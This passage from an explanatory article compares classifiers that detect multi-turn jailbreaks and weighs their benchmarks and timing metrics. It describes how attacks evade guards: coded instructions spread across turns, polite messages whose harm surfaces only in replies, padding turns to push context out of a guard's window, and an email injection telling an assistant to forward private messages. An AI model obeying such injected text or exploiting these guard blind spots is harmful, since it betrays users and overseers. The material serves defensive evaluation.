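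An AUC of 0.31 at $W = 3$ means a random successful attack scores below a random innocent conversation about 69% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks only after flagging most innocent users. Inverting the score wouldn't help in practice, because the human-written attacks score above innocent conversations on the same model.

Sheta and colleagues read the successful attacks and found that the attacker's messages were neutral and formal, and rarely stated the harmful request. The harmful content usually appeared in the assistant's reply, which the scanner never reads. Real WildChat users are sometimes emotional or discuss sensitive subjects, so their messages can produce a stronger unsafe gradient than the attacker's polite questions.

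The scanner's use of the highest score across windows may also contribute. The successful attacks averaged about three user turns, while 63% of the innocent conversations had at least four, so the innocent ones had more windows and more chances of a high score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full-history version takes no maximum and still had an AUC of 0.32.

Restricting the input to user messages also hurt Llama Guard 3. Its AUC on the successful automated attacks was 0.14 when given single turns and 0.19 when given all the user's messages. Sheta and colleagues don't treat this as a general failure of Llama Guard, which its developers built to judge replies as well as requests.

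### A detector that did better with history

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) found the opposite pattern with a detector called JDPI. The detector uses a small model that turns each text into a point in space, trained to place harmful texts closer to each other and further from harmless ones. It then clusters the harmful and harmless texts separately and stores the centre of each cluster as a "prototype".

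To score a new text, JDPI measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest benign one:

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/c}}{e^{-d_h/c} + e^{-d_b/c}}$$

The constant $c$ controls how sharply the score responds to a difference in distance. If the text is equally far from both prototypes, the score is 0.5.

Qiu and Li tested JDPI on 896 conversations, 568 of them attacks in which the attacker replaced words with a code and spread the instructions over several turns. At every user turn, they ran JDPI once on the latest message alone and once on all the user's messages so far. They counted a conversation as flagged if JDPI raised an alarm at any turn.

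| Input at each check | Attacks missed, of 568 | False alarms, of 328 innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user turn | 36 (6.3%) | 168 (51.2%) |
| All user turns so far | 24 (4.2%) | 72 (22.0%) |

Including the history reduced false alarms on both kinds of innocent conversation. In the 168 conversations where nothing looked harmful, false alarms fell from 48 to none. In the 160 that contained harmful or toxic words but had a harmless goal, they fell from 120 to 72. Context should help in this way, since earlier messages can show why someone used an alarming word.

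Qiu and Li refined the detector in five rounds, and the table describes the last one. After every round, the detector raised fewer false alarms when it read the history. It missed fewer attacks with the history after three of the rounds but more after the other two, including the first, when the history raised misses from 2.8% to 4.9%. The evidence that history reduces false alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps catch more attacks.

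Qiu and Li chose the thresholds on complete prompts, each containing the whole request in a single message, and kept them fixed when the detector read partial conversations. An ordinary classifier built on the same model flagged 11% of innocent examples when they were presented as complete prompts, but 100% of innocent conversations when it ran at every turn, with or without the history. JDPI's 51% on single turns may therefore partly reflect a threshold that was wrong for short inputs. Choosing a separate threshold for single turns would show how much of the improvement comes from history.

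Amazon's commercial guard, Bedrock Guardrail, also did somewhat better with more text in *Poly-Guard* (2025). On cases based on the Florida Bar's rules for lawyers, its F1 was 0.29 on single requests and 0.40 on conversations, and its false positive rate fell from 5.4% to 0.9%. The guard still caught only a quarter of the violations in conversations. On cases based on the California Bar's rules, its F1 also rose, but its false positive rate rose from 2% to 4%.

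### The full conversation against the last five turns

General-purpose guards can take most conversations whole as input. Albrethsen and colleagues tested whether reading the whole conversation helps by giving four models either the full conversation or its last five turns. One was GPT-5 Nano, a general language model that they instructed to act as a guard, and the other three were specialised guards.

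| Model | F1, full conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four classifiers did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's performance dropped the most, while Qwen3Guard's didn't drop at all. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the drops to the harmless opening of an attack, which dilutes the harmful content. This is consistent with the *LongGuard* experiment, where Llama Guard 4's recall fell from 56% at 250 words to 25% at 1,000.

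The comparison is less informative about innocent conversations. Half of them had four turns or fewer, so for those the five-turn window was identical to the full conversation. The attacks had a median of seven turns, so in a typical attack the window removed only the first two. A window of five might do much worse against attacks of 30 turns.

Zscaler's test offers a rougher comparison with a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B, a capable general model, had a recall of 36.2% and a false positive rate of 3.4% when it read the last four turns. When Hu and colleagues had it examine the full conversation from three angles (the user's intent, the possible harm and known attack patterns) and take a majority vote, recall was 37.0% and the false positive rate was 3.2%. The model gained very little from reading the full conversation, but the instructions also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect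 of the amount of text.

### Instructions hidden in an email

History can also be irrelevant when the attack comes from outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise new emails, and a stranger has written in one of them that the assistant should forward the user's private messages. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user is innocent, and the stranger's entire instruction is in that one email.

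Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a classifier that Google DeepMind tested as a defence. It read the system's standing instructions, the conversation history and the retrieved email together. The researchers remark that the instructions and history are "not particularly relevant" to spotting an injection, and that reading only the email might work better. They list this as a limitation but didn't test reading the email alone, so their suggestion is a reasonable guess.

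The classifier flagged 31% of harmless emails in the tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Shi and colleagues suspect this happened because the classifier was trained on harmful content in general and the harmless test emails were spam. The false alarms therefore aren't evidence that the history diluted anything.

Another of their classifiers read the user's request and the action the assistant was about to take, but not the email, and judged whether the action fitted the request. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send an email, something is probably wrong. This defence kept a high detection rate even when attackers adapted to it. It works less well when the injected action resembles the requested one, for example when the user has asked the assistant to forward some emails and the injection changes only the address.

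So the conversation history doesn't help much in detecting hidden instructions in an email, but a classifier needs the user's request to judge whether the assistant is still doing what the user asked. An operator could run both checks, each on a different input.

### Why the results disagree

Sheta and colleagues found that including the conversation history made detection worse on Llama, while Qiu and Li found that it helped. Both detectors read only the user's messages, so the missing replies can't explain the disagreement. The missing replies probably explain part of the failure on automated attacks, where the replies contained most of the harmful content. Zscaler's classifier reads earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Reading both sides doesn't guarantee detection, since the automated attack X-Teaming got past all three guards that Wang and colleagues tested with the dialogue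 history.

Training probably matters more. GradSafe's reference direction comes from single prompts, and according to Chen and colleagues, developers train guards almost entirely on short text, so long transcripts differ from the data behind both. JDPI was trained on coded conversations like those in its test, and its thresholds came from complete prompts. The user's combined messages increasingly resemble a complete prompt as the conversation goes on, while a single message usually doesn't. Zscaler trained its classifier on 98,626 whole conversations, and it does well on whole conversations.

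A classifier can work from a short input if it was trained on inputs in the same form. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guards on multi-turn conversations compressed into a single short prompt, for example as a hyphenated list. The best version had a recall of 93.8% on a multi-turn test while reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. Recall doesn't measure how many innocent users the guard would stop, but the result suggests that a guard may not need the full transcript to recognise an attack spread across it.

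One experiment counts against the training explanation. Sheta and colleagues built a reference direction from multi-turn examples, which had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary one. That pilot used only 20 attacks and 20 innocent conversations, so the 0.03 gap could easily be chance. It also changed only the reference direction.

The attacks also differ in how much of the conversation a detector needs to read. Many human-written attacks seem to include at least one message that looks suspicious on its own, since otherwise single turns could not have reached an AUC of 0.81. In the coded attacks, one message may explain the code and another may use it, so a detector needs both. A window that is long enough for the human-written attacks can therefore be too short for the coded ones.

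Finally, the measured value of context depends on which innocent conversations the test uses. About half of those in the JDPI test contained alarming words with a harmless purpose, so reading the history could prevent many false alarms. WildChat conversations wander between subjects, so their history often adds unrelated material. Easy innocent data can hide this problem. With a window of three, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98 against short, polite synthetic conversations and 0.76 against WildChat, and a threshold chosen on the synthetic set flagged over 90% of the WildChat conversations.

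### Choosing a window

An operator using a guard trained on short text should start with a short window and keep the highest score, because in tests of such guards, extra text mostly had no effect or made them worse. One turn is sometimes too short, since the café question on Mill Road looks harmless without the turns before it. Five turns is a reasonable starting point for guards like those that Albrethsen and colleagues tested, but they compared only two settings, and their results don't suggest that five is better than three or eight.

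For a classifier trained on whole conversations, the full history is the better default, though there is usually a limit on how much it can read. Zscaler's classifier keeps the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each. That limit is several times the length of the average conversation in its test but less than a quarter of the longest one. An attacker who can write 30 turns can push the opening turns out of the classifier's input.

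Turns are also a poor measure of how much text the classifier reads. A single turn with a pasted 5,000-word report contains more text than most whole conversations, and the report will dilute a harmful request that follows it. It makes sense to limit the window by words as well as turns, and to split very long messages into pieces.

Each window size needs its own threshold, and JDPI shows what can happen without one. Sheta and colleagues recommend choosing the window and threshold separately for each model, using real innocent conversations. The test attacks should include some that span more turns than the window covers. If every attack fits inside five turns, the test will make a five-turn window look safer than it is.

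An operator can also run the classifier on both a short window and the full history, and raise an alarm if either score is high. This should catch some attacks that one input alone would miss, but it takes more computation and raises more false alarms. If the classifier flags 1% of innocent conversations on each input, using both will flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much the two sets of flagged conversations overlap.

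Training one classifier to use both kinds of evidence may avoid that drawback. Zscaler's classifier has one component that compares summaries of the turns and another that looks back at individual words. With only the summaries, recall was 90.8% and the false positive rate was 5.1%. With only the words, they were 78.3% and 3.0%. The complete classifier had higher recall and a lower false positive rate than either component alone. Adding the word component to the summary component nearly halved the false positive rate.

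## Carrying a summary of earlier turns forward

A classifier that rereads the full conversation before each reply repeats most of its work. When the man on Mill Road asks about cafés, it processes his breakup question for the third time. It could instead process each turn once, store the result, and combine the stored results whenever a new turn arrives.

The stored result is usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The list has the same length however long the turn is, so some detail is lost. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) distinguishes between defences that reason over the accumulated dialogue, those that store information in a graph or a recurrent network, and those that add up evidence of risk. A recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each new input.

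### DeepContext's running memory

DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built at Highflame, uses a recurrent network. When a message arrives, a small language model called BERT converts it into an embedding $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. Highflame trained this step to give more weight to the words that matter most for recognising attacks.

The network then combines $e_t$ with its memory of the earlier turns, $h_{t-1}$, which has 2,048 numbers in each of three layers. It does this with two "gates", small calculations whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The reset gate sets how much of the old memory goes into a proposed new memory, $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate, $z_t$, sets how much of the proposal replaces the old memory:

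$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication happens number by number, so each number in the memory has its own gate value. Suppose one of them stands at 0.6 after the man mentions that his former girlfriend blocked him, and that he then asks ten questions about trains, each with a proposed value of 0. If the update gate is 0.1 every time, the number falls to $0.6 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.21. If the gate is 0.01, it falls only to 0.54. Training determines how the gates respond to different messages, so the network can learn to change its memory a lot after a revealing message and very little after small talk. (In a real network, a single number rarely has a meaning as neat as this.)

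A running memory could also obscure a sudden, blatant attack, so Albrethsen and colleagues give the final classifier both the memory, after one more transformation, and the unmodified embedding of the latest turn. If someone sends an openly harmful request after twenty harmless messages, the classifier can use that request's embedding directly, whatever the memory contains.

The paper gives the scores for two sample attacks. In one, the first five messages score below 0.15. The assistant's third reply scores 0.42, the user's next message scores 0.86, and the system blocks it. In the other, from a public hacking event, the user asks some questions about who has authority over the assistant, then asks "Who do you think I am?" The system scores that question 0.54 and blocks it. The user later claims to be an administrator, so the block was arguably right, but a curious user could have asked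 the same questions.

### How DeepContext performed

On the 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 innocent conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 0.83, a precision of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.84. That works out to about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the innocent conversations. The next best classifiers, Granite Guardian 3.3 and Meta's small Llama Prompt Guard 2, each had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext also had the highest F1 (0.98) on a standard set of single messages, where it caught every attack with a precision of 0.95. The memory can't help with single messages, so this result suggests that the direct path works.

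DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on both a large data-centre chip and a much cheaper one, and 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The paper's speed figures for rival models are less reliable, because it lists Granite Guardian's time per turn as 125 milliseconds in a table and 1,430 in the discussion, without explaining the difference. DeepContext is faster than Granite Guardian by either figure. It is also faster than Llama Guard 4, which took 43 milliseconds, and Qwen3Guard, which took 64, but few users would notice differences that small.

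Highflame tested its own product, DeepContext, partly on data from collections it had also used for training. Those collections supplied 70 of the 210 attacks and 200 of the 800 innocent conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues kept the test conversations out of the training data, but conversations from one collection often share a style, which gives DeepContext an advantage over guards trained on other data.

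The bigger gap is that the paper never tests DeepContext without its memory. Highflame trained it on 437,058 sequences, about a fifth of them malicious, including many multi-turn attacks. A classifier with the same training but no memory might have done nearly as well, or much worse. The attacks also had a median of seven turns, against four for the benign conversations, and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns roughly. The single-message result shows that DeepContext doesn't depend entirely on length, but length could still have helped it on longer conversations.

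Another experiment suggests that Albrethsen and colleagues' claim of a "victory of state over scale" was premature. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a detector that tracks how far a conversation has drifted from the user's original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. The researchers trained a small network on these signals using only synthetic conversations, then tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 innocent conversations, each with three user turns.

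This detector had an AUC of 0.919, well above the 0.695 of a small Llama Guard model that read the full transcript. But the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which also read the full transcript, had an AUC of 0.997. The conversations had only three user turns, so there was little room for dilution. The attacks and the innocent conversations also came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart. Even so, a guard that rereads a short conversation can beat one that carries a summary.

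### Summaries that can refer back to the words

DeepContext blends all the earlier turns into one memory, while Hu and colleagues at Zscaler keep a separate summary of each turn, along with an embedding for every token in it. Their classifier works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, so its output for turn 5 does not depend on turn 3. The input includes a marker that shows whether the user or the assistant wrote the turn. For each turn, the model produces a summary of 768 numbers, plus another 768 numbers for each token.

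The second stage starts with the turn summaries and one extra slot for the whole conversation. The model adds information about position and speaker to each summary. It uses attention to compare the summaries with one another, so it can detect patterns such as a user returning to a topic that the assistant refused earlier. It also compares each summary with the individual tokens of all the turns. For example, a summary of turn 3 might include only that the man is thinking about writing to someone. The model can recover "Mill Road" from the tokens and match it to the street in the question about cafés.

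Going back to the words adds little computation. With 24 turns of 256 tokens each, comparing 25 slots with all 6,144 tokens takes about 154,000 comparisons per layer, compared with the 1.6 million needed to read the turns separately. The model repeats the second stage four times, combines the results into one representation of the conversation, and turns that into a probability.

On the 14,038 test conversations, Zscaler's classifier had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models tested. Zscaler's classifier caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 2.8%, while Claude caught 78.3% with a false positive rate of 5.8%.

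Zscaler's model had an advantage, though. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks (55%) for the benchmark, and several of these attack types also appear in the training data. Among other checks, they removed test conversations whose first or last user message matched one in the training set, but conversations made by similar methods can still resemble each other in other ways. The model's lead over Claude would probably be smaller on attacks from an unfamiliar source.

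Unlike Highflame, Zscaler tested its model with parts removed. When Hu and colleagues only averaged the turn summaries, the AUC was 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full model, so the second stage helps.

The evidence for going back to the words is weaker. Without that component, the false positive rate nearly doubled, as the previous section described, but AUC fell only from 0.987 to 0.980. All the versions used a threshold of 0.5, and a higher one might have removed some of the extra false alarms while lowering recall somewhat. The number of layers in the second stage made little difference. The version with one layer had an AUC of 0.977, and those with two to five layers scored between 0.982 and 0.987, with no clear trend.

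Hu and colleagues also measured which turns received the most attention in 1,000 of the conversations. In innocent conversations, about 40% of the attention between summaries went to the first three turns. In attacks, more of it went to later turns, and the component that attends to the original words gave turn 21 about 16 times as much weight as in innocent conversations. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation, but the difference may partly reflect length, because an eight-turn conversation has no turn 21.

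### Zscaler's untested early alarm

Hu and colleagues write that a better detector should flag an attack as early as possible, but they report no results on conversation prefixes and no processing times.

The second stage also uses attention in both directions, so turn 8 can change the representation of turn 3. The classifier can still run during a conversation, and at turn 5 it would use only the first five turns. An operator could store the first stage's results, run that stage only on each new turn, and then rerun the second stage, which takes less compute.

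Nobody knows how good the scores would be. The model learned from whole conversations, about half of them successful attacks, and an attack that has only reached its third turn may not resemble anything in its training data. The design includes a component that could score each turn, but Hu and colleagues did not train it in these experiments. An operator who wants to use this classifier for early alarms should first test it on prefixes, including the openings of many innocent conversations.

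### Rewriting the conversation as one prompt

Kim's Defensive M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn") produces a summary that a person can read. It deletes the assistant's replies and lists the user's messages in order, without shortening or paraphrasing them. The list can use hyphens, numbers or a layout that resembles computer code. Kim argues that attackers reveal their intent mainly in their own messages, while replies add many tokens and comparatively little evidence.

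The Mill Road conversation would become a list of three items: the breakup, the street and the cafés. The list would omit the assistant's suggestion that the man leave her alone, but a classifier would learn little from it beyond what is in his own messages. Omitting the assistant's replies matters much more for the automated attacks that Sheta and colleagues studied, where the harmful content mostly appeared in those replies.

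Kim reports that compression reduced the training data from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000, for 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user turns. Only part of this reduction comes from the compression itself. About 7.3 million of the 15.7 million tokens come from generating assistant replies, which some attack collections lack. The other 8.5 million come from training on every prefix of every conversation, while Defensive M2S trains on each conversation once. By a rough calculation from Kim's formula, training once on each full conversation would take about 1.5 million tokens, so removing the replies reduces the total about ninefold rather than 93-fold.

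A guard also needs the prefixes to run during a conversation. Kim used only conversations with at least eight user turns, so every list in the compressed training data has at least eight items. An operator could still add a line to the list after each message and rerun the guard, but at the second or third message the input would be shorter than any the guard was trained on.

Kim trained three existing guards on each of the three layouts and compared them with versions that read the full conversation. The table gives recall on SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks, averaged over three training runs.

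| Guard | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Code layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Compression lowered recall in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is the 93.8% that Kim presents as the best result, and there are two reasons to distrust it. Replacing the hyphens with numbers, which hardly changes the guard's input, cut Qwen3Guard's recall to 33.6%. The full-conversation version of Qwen3Guard also scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, which is unlikely if training changed the model differently each time. The 39-point improvement is measured against that baseline, so it would be wrong if the baseline is.

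Kim measured false positives only on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 innocent conversations, using Llama Guard and a single training run. With the hyphen layout, the guard caught 98.0% of these attacks and flagged about one innocent conversation, but the same guard and layout caught only 24.1% of attacks on SafeDialBench. Training one guard on all three layouts together didn't help, and Qwen3Guard's recall with hyphens fell to 31.4%. Kim didn't test attackers who know about the compression.

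### The path a conversation takes

Embeddings also make it possible to measure how a conversation changes while ignoring what it is about. Each message's embedding is a point in space, and the conversation is a path through those points. The path is long if the messages keep changing, and direct if they move steadily in one direction. An attacker steering the assistant towards a forbidden subject might leave a recognisable path before any message looks harmful.

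*PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore by Muberra Ozmen and Subhabrata Majumdar, tests this idea. They used software to run 7,525 escalating attacks against four language models, stopping each attack when it succeeded or after eight exchanges (each a user message and its reply). They measured each path's length, directness and other features, such as the longest steady decline in any direction, and trained simple classifiers on those measurements.

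All 7,525 conversations in the study are attacks, and the classifiers had to predict which ones would succeed. An AUC of 0.65 after four exchanges therefore doesn't show that the method can separate attackers from ordinary users.

In the first experiment, the classifiers used measurements of the whole path and had an AUC of 0.991. But failed attacks always ran for eight exchanges, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so counting the exchanges was enough to tell them apart. Removing the count from the data made no difference, because the length of the path carried the same information.

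For the second experiment, Ozmen and Majumdar took the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six exchanges and cut them all to six. AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They used a formula to compare this result with the first one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the average scores of the successful and failed attacks, measured in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a distance of 3.35, and 0.70 corresponds to 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add, and length accounts for about 95% of the total. The exact share depends on that assumption, but length clearly explains most of the first result.

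The third experiment shortened the conversations from six exchanges to two, and AUC declined slowly from 0.697 to 0.609. With only two exchanges, the classifier caught 59% of the attacks that would later succeed, and 31% of its alarms were correct, compared with 22% for alarms raised at random. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.488 on the same two exchanges. That score alone doesn't show that it failed to detect attacks, because a perfect attack classifier would flag every conversation in this test and have an AUC of 0.5. But Llama Guard flagged only 4% of the attacks that would succeed, so it wasn't recognising them as attacks either.

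Cutting every conversation to six exchanges also removed most of the successful attacks from the test. About 5,200 of the 7,525 attacks succeeded, but only about 640 of those lasted the six exchanges needed to be included. The early signal in *PsychoPass* was therefore found in attacks that succeeded slowly, while the typical attack ended after three or four exchanges. All the attacks used one method, and a single language model judged which had succeeded.

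The first experiment still shows why other studies should control for conversation length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* found an existing dataset in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so length alone gives an AUC of 1.0. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without matching conversations by length. Hu and colleagues took the smaller precaution of adding 278 long innocent conversations to their test. Highflame's comparison does not control for length.

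### What each method discards

The methods differ in what they throw away, and in whether anyone has shown that they work before a conversation is complete.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Running it at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | One memory of fixed size and the latest turn's embedding | The wording of earlier turns | Designed for this |
| Hu and colleagues | Summaries and token embeddings for up to 24 turns | Older turns, and anything beyond 256 tokens in a turn | Possible, but without results on prefixes |
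| Defensive M2S | The user's messages, word for word | The assistant's replies | Possible, but trained only on long, complete conversations |
| *PsychoPass* | Measurements of the path | What the messages are about | Tested from two exchanges onwards, only on attacks |

Suppose the man on Mill Road asks his ten questions about trains, and gets ten answers, before he asks about the cafés, so that the café question is turn 25. Zscaler's classifier keeps turns 2 to 25, so it loses the message in which he wrote that the woman had blocked his number but keeps the one about her street. Defensive M2S keeps both messages in a list of 13 items, ten of them about trains. *PsychoPass* would measure a large shift in topic from breakups to railways, but anyone planning a trip to get over a breakup might make the same shift.

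Whether DeepContext retains enough of the first message depends on how its gates respond to questions about trains, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a test with this kind of padding. An operator couldn't find out by looking at the memory, because it consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

A written note avoids that difficulty. A note such as "His former partner has blocked him, and he knows her street" would stay the same however many questions about trains followed, and a reviewer could check it against the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use the notes in later conversations, for a limited time and only where there is a serious safety concern. The system covers suicide, self-harm and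 harm to others, not jailbreaks, and the notes go to ChatGPT rather than to a separate classifier.

OpenAI reports that, on its own difficult test cases, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the underlying rates. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a false note can make every later question from an innocent user look suspicious, and the user has no way of knowing why.

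## Measuring how early an attack is caught

Suppose two classifiers raise an alarm on the Mill Road conversation, one when the man asks about the cafés and the other only after the assistant has listed them. Only the first could have kept the list from him, but in a test on finished conversations each has caught one attack, so their recall is the same. The recall that Hu and colleagues report also doesn't show how early an attack was caught.

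### Compliance point and detection lead

Measuring timing requires a moment to measure from. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use the compliance point $c$, which is the first turn at which the assistant gives harmful content. The detection lead is the number of turns by which the alarm precedes it:

$$\text{lead} = c - \hat{t}$$

In the Mill Road conversation, the assistant would list the cafés at turn 6. An alarm at turn 5 has a lead of 1. If the first alarm comes at turn 7, when the man asks which café has a view of the street, the lead is −1 and he already has the list.

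Yan and colleagues count a user's message and the reply to it as one turn. The café question and the list are then both in turn 3, so an alarm on the question has a lead of 0, even though it comes in time to block the list. An alarm raised after checking the finished reply also has a lead of 0, but by then the list has been written. A published lead is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a turn and whether the check runs before or after the reply.

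The lead also depends on the assistant. If a developer trains the assistant to resist an attack for three more turns, every detector that still raises its alarm at the same turn gains three turns of lead.

### Who decides when the assistant complied

In *SafeDream*, three language models judge each reply without the conversation before it, and the compliance point is the first reply that at least two of them label harmful. None of them would be likely to label a list of cafés harmful, so the Mill Road conversation would probably have no compliance point. Yan and colleagues mention other conventions, including one that judges only the final reply, so that no attack could succeed before its last turn.

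They also measured how the lead changes with the number of judges who must agree. The table gives the average lead, in exchanges, on their main dataset. WildGuard is a guard that scores each exchange separately. TARS trains the assistant itself to resist attacks, and its first refusal counts as the alarm.

| Detector | One judge is enough | Two must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
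| WildGuard | −3.17 | −0.53 | −0.12 |
| TARS | −2.28 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SafeDream | −1.53 | 1.11 | 1.54 |

Each detector's alarms are the same in every column, and only the compliance point changes. SafeDream's average alarm comes about one exchange before compliance if two judges must agree, and one and a half exchanges after it if one judge is enough. The difference is 2.6 exchanges, in conversations that average about five. The detectors stay in the same order because moving the compliance point shifts all their leads by nearly the same amount. The table is decent evidence that SafeDream raises alarms earlier than the other two detectors, but whether it raises them early enough depends on which judges are used to decide when the model complied.

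Missed attacks also complicate the average lead, because they have no alarm turn to subtract. Yan and colleagues define the average over all attacks but don't say what value a missed one gets, and SafeDream missed 11.3% of attacks on this dataset. They also report that SafeDream raised an alarm earlier than WildGuard in 98.1% of attacks. Since SafeDream caught only 88.7% of attacks, that figure must leave out at least some of the missed ones, and the average lead may too.

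### Mean turns to detection

A simpler measure, mean turns to detection, is the average turn at which the detector raises an alarm. It doesn't require a compliance point, but it usually covers only the attacks that the detector caught, which can make a worse detector look faster.

Suppose detector A catches 4 of 10 attacks, all at turn 2, so its mean detection turn is 2.0. Detector B catches the same four at turn 2 and five more at turn 6, so its mean is $(4 \times 2 + 5 \times 6)/9$, or about 4.2. B is never later than A on any attack, and its mean is higher only because it includes five attacks that A misses.

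The same thing may have happened in the test of DeepContext, Highflame's detector with a running memory. The last column is calculated from the recall and the test's total of 210 attacks.

| Detector | Mean turns to detection | Recall | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.12 | 36% | about 76 |
| DeepContext | 4.24 | 83% | about 174 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 5.03 | 57% | about 120 |
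| Azure Prompt Shield | 8.00 | 11% | about 23 |

Qwen3Guard has the lowest mean detection turn of the ten detectors, but also one of the lowest recalls. Albrethsen and colleagues point this out and suggest that it mostly catches obvious attacks, which keeps its mean low. If DeepContext caught all 76 of Qwen3Guard's attacks just as early, it would need to catch its other 98 at about turn 5.1 on average to have a mean of 4.24. The published figures are consistent with DeepContext never being slower than Qwen3Guard, but also with it being slower on the obvious attacks.

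Albrethsen and colleagues are less careful with Azure's guard, calling its mean of 8.00 a drastic lag. That mean comes from about 23 attacks, which may have been long ones. Their test also has no compliance points, so we can't tell how many of DeepContext's alarms came before the harm.

### Scores that combine delay and error

Researchers who look for signs of illness in people's online posts ran into this problem years earlier. Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, gathered the Reddit posts of 137 people who said they had a diagnosis of depression and 755 other users. A system reads each person's posts in order and can raise an alarm after any of them. Their score, ERDE (early risk detection error), assigns a cost to each person:

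$$\text{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{fp} & \text{for a false alarm} \\ c_{fn} & \text{for a missed case} \\ c_{tp}\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{1+e^{\,k-o}}\right) & \text{for a correct alarm after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{for correctly raising no alarm} \end{cases}$$

The system's score is the average penalty, so lower is better. The number $o$ is a soft deadline, at which a correct alarm receives half the maximum penalty for lateness. With $c_{fn}$ and $c_{tp}$ both set to 1, a very late correct alarm is penalized as much as a miss. A false alarm is penalized much less, because Losada and Crestani suggest setting $c_{fp}$ to the share of positive cases. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives this value as 0.129 for the 2017 round of eRisk, a yearly competition.

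With a deadline of 5, the ERDE penalty for a correct alarm is 0.12 after three posts, 0.50 after five and 0.88 after seven. If each turn counts as a post, detector A gets a penalty of 0.05 for each of its four early alarms and 1 for each of its six misses, an average of 0.62 over the ten attacks. B gets 0.05 four times, 0.73 five times and 1 once, an average of 0.48. ERDE therefore correctly ranks B above A.

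It can also go badly wrong, as it did in the 2021 competition. *Overview of eRisk 2021* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which systems looked for compulsive gamblers, who made up 164 of 2,348 users. The table shows three of the entries, from two teams, UNSL and RELAI.

| Entry | Precision | Recall | Median posts before alarm | ERDE, deadline 5 | ERDE, deadline 50 | Latency-weighted F1 |
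|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSL 2 | 58.6% | 93.9% | 11 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| RELAI 0 | 13.8% | 98.8% | 1 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.243 |
| RELAI 4 | 7.0% | 100% | 1 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.131 |

RELAI 4 has a precision of 7.0%, and gamblers were 7.0% of the users, so it must have flagged almost everyone. It still gets a better ERDE score than UNSL 2 when the deadline is 5 posts, even though UNSL 2 found 94% of the gamblers and most of its alarms were correct. UNSL 2 typically waited for 11 posts, and with that deadline ERDE penalizes a correct alarm that late almost exactly as much as a miss. With a deadline of 50, UNSL 2 scores much better than RELAI 4. Because the deadline can change which system ranks higher, anyone who uses ERDE for chat needs a reason for choosing it, such as how soon the assistant usually complies.

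Parapar and colleagues complain that ERDE's penalty for delay rises too abruptly, that it applies even to an alarm on the first post, and that the resulting score is hard to interpret. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) proposes measuring delay as the percentage of a person's posts read so far. Parapar and colleagues object that the number of posts still to come is unknown in a live system. ERDE is still used, and *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds a version of it into the training objective.

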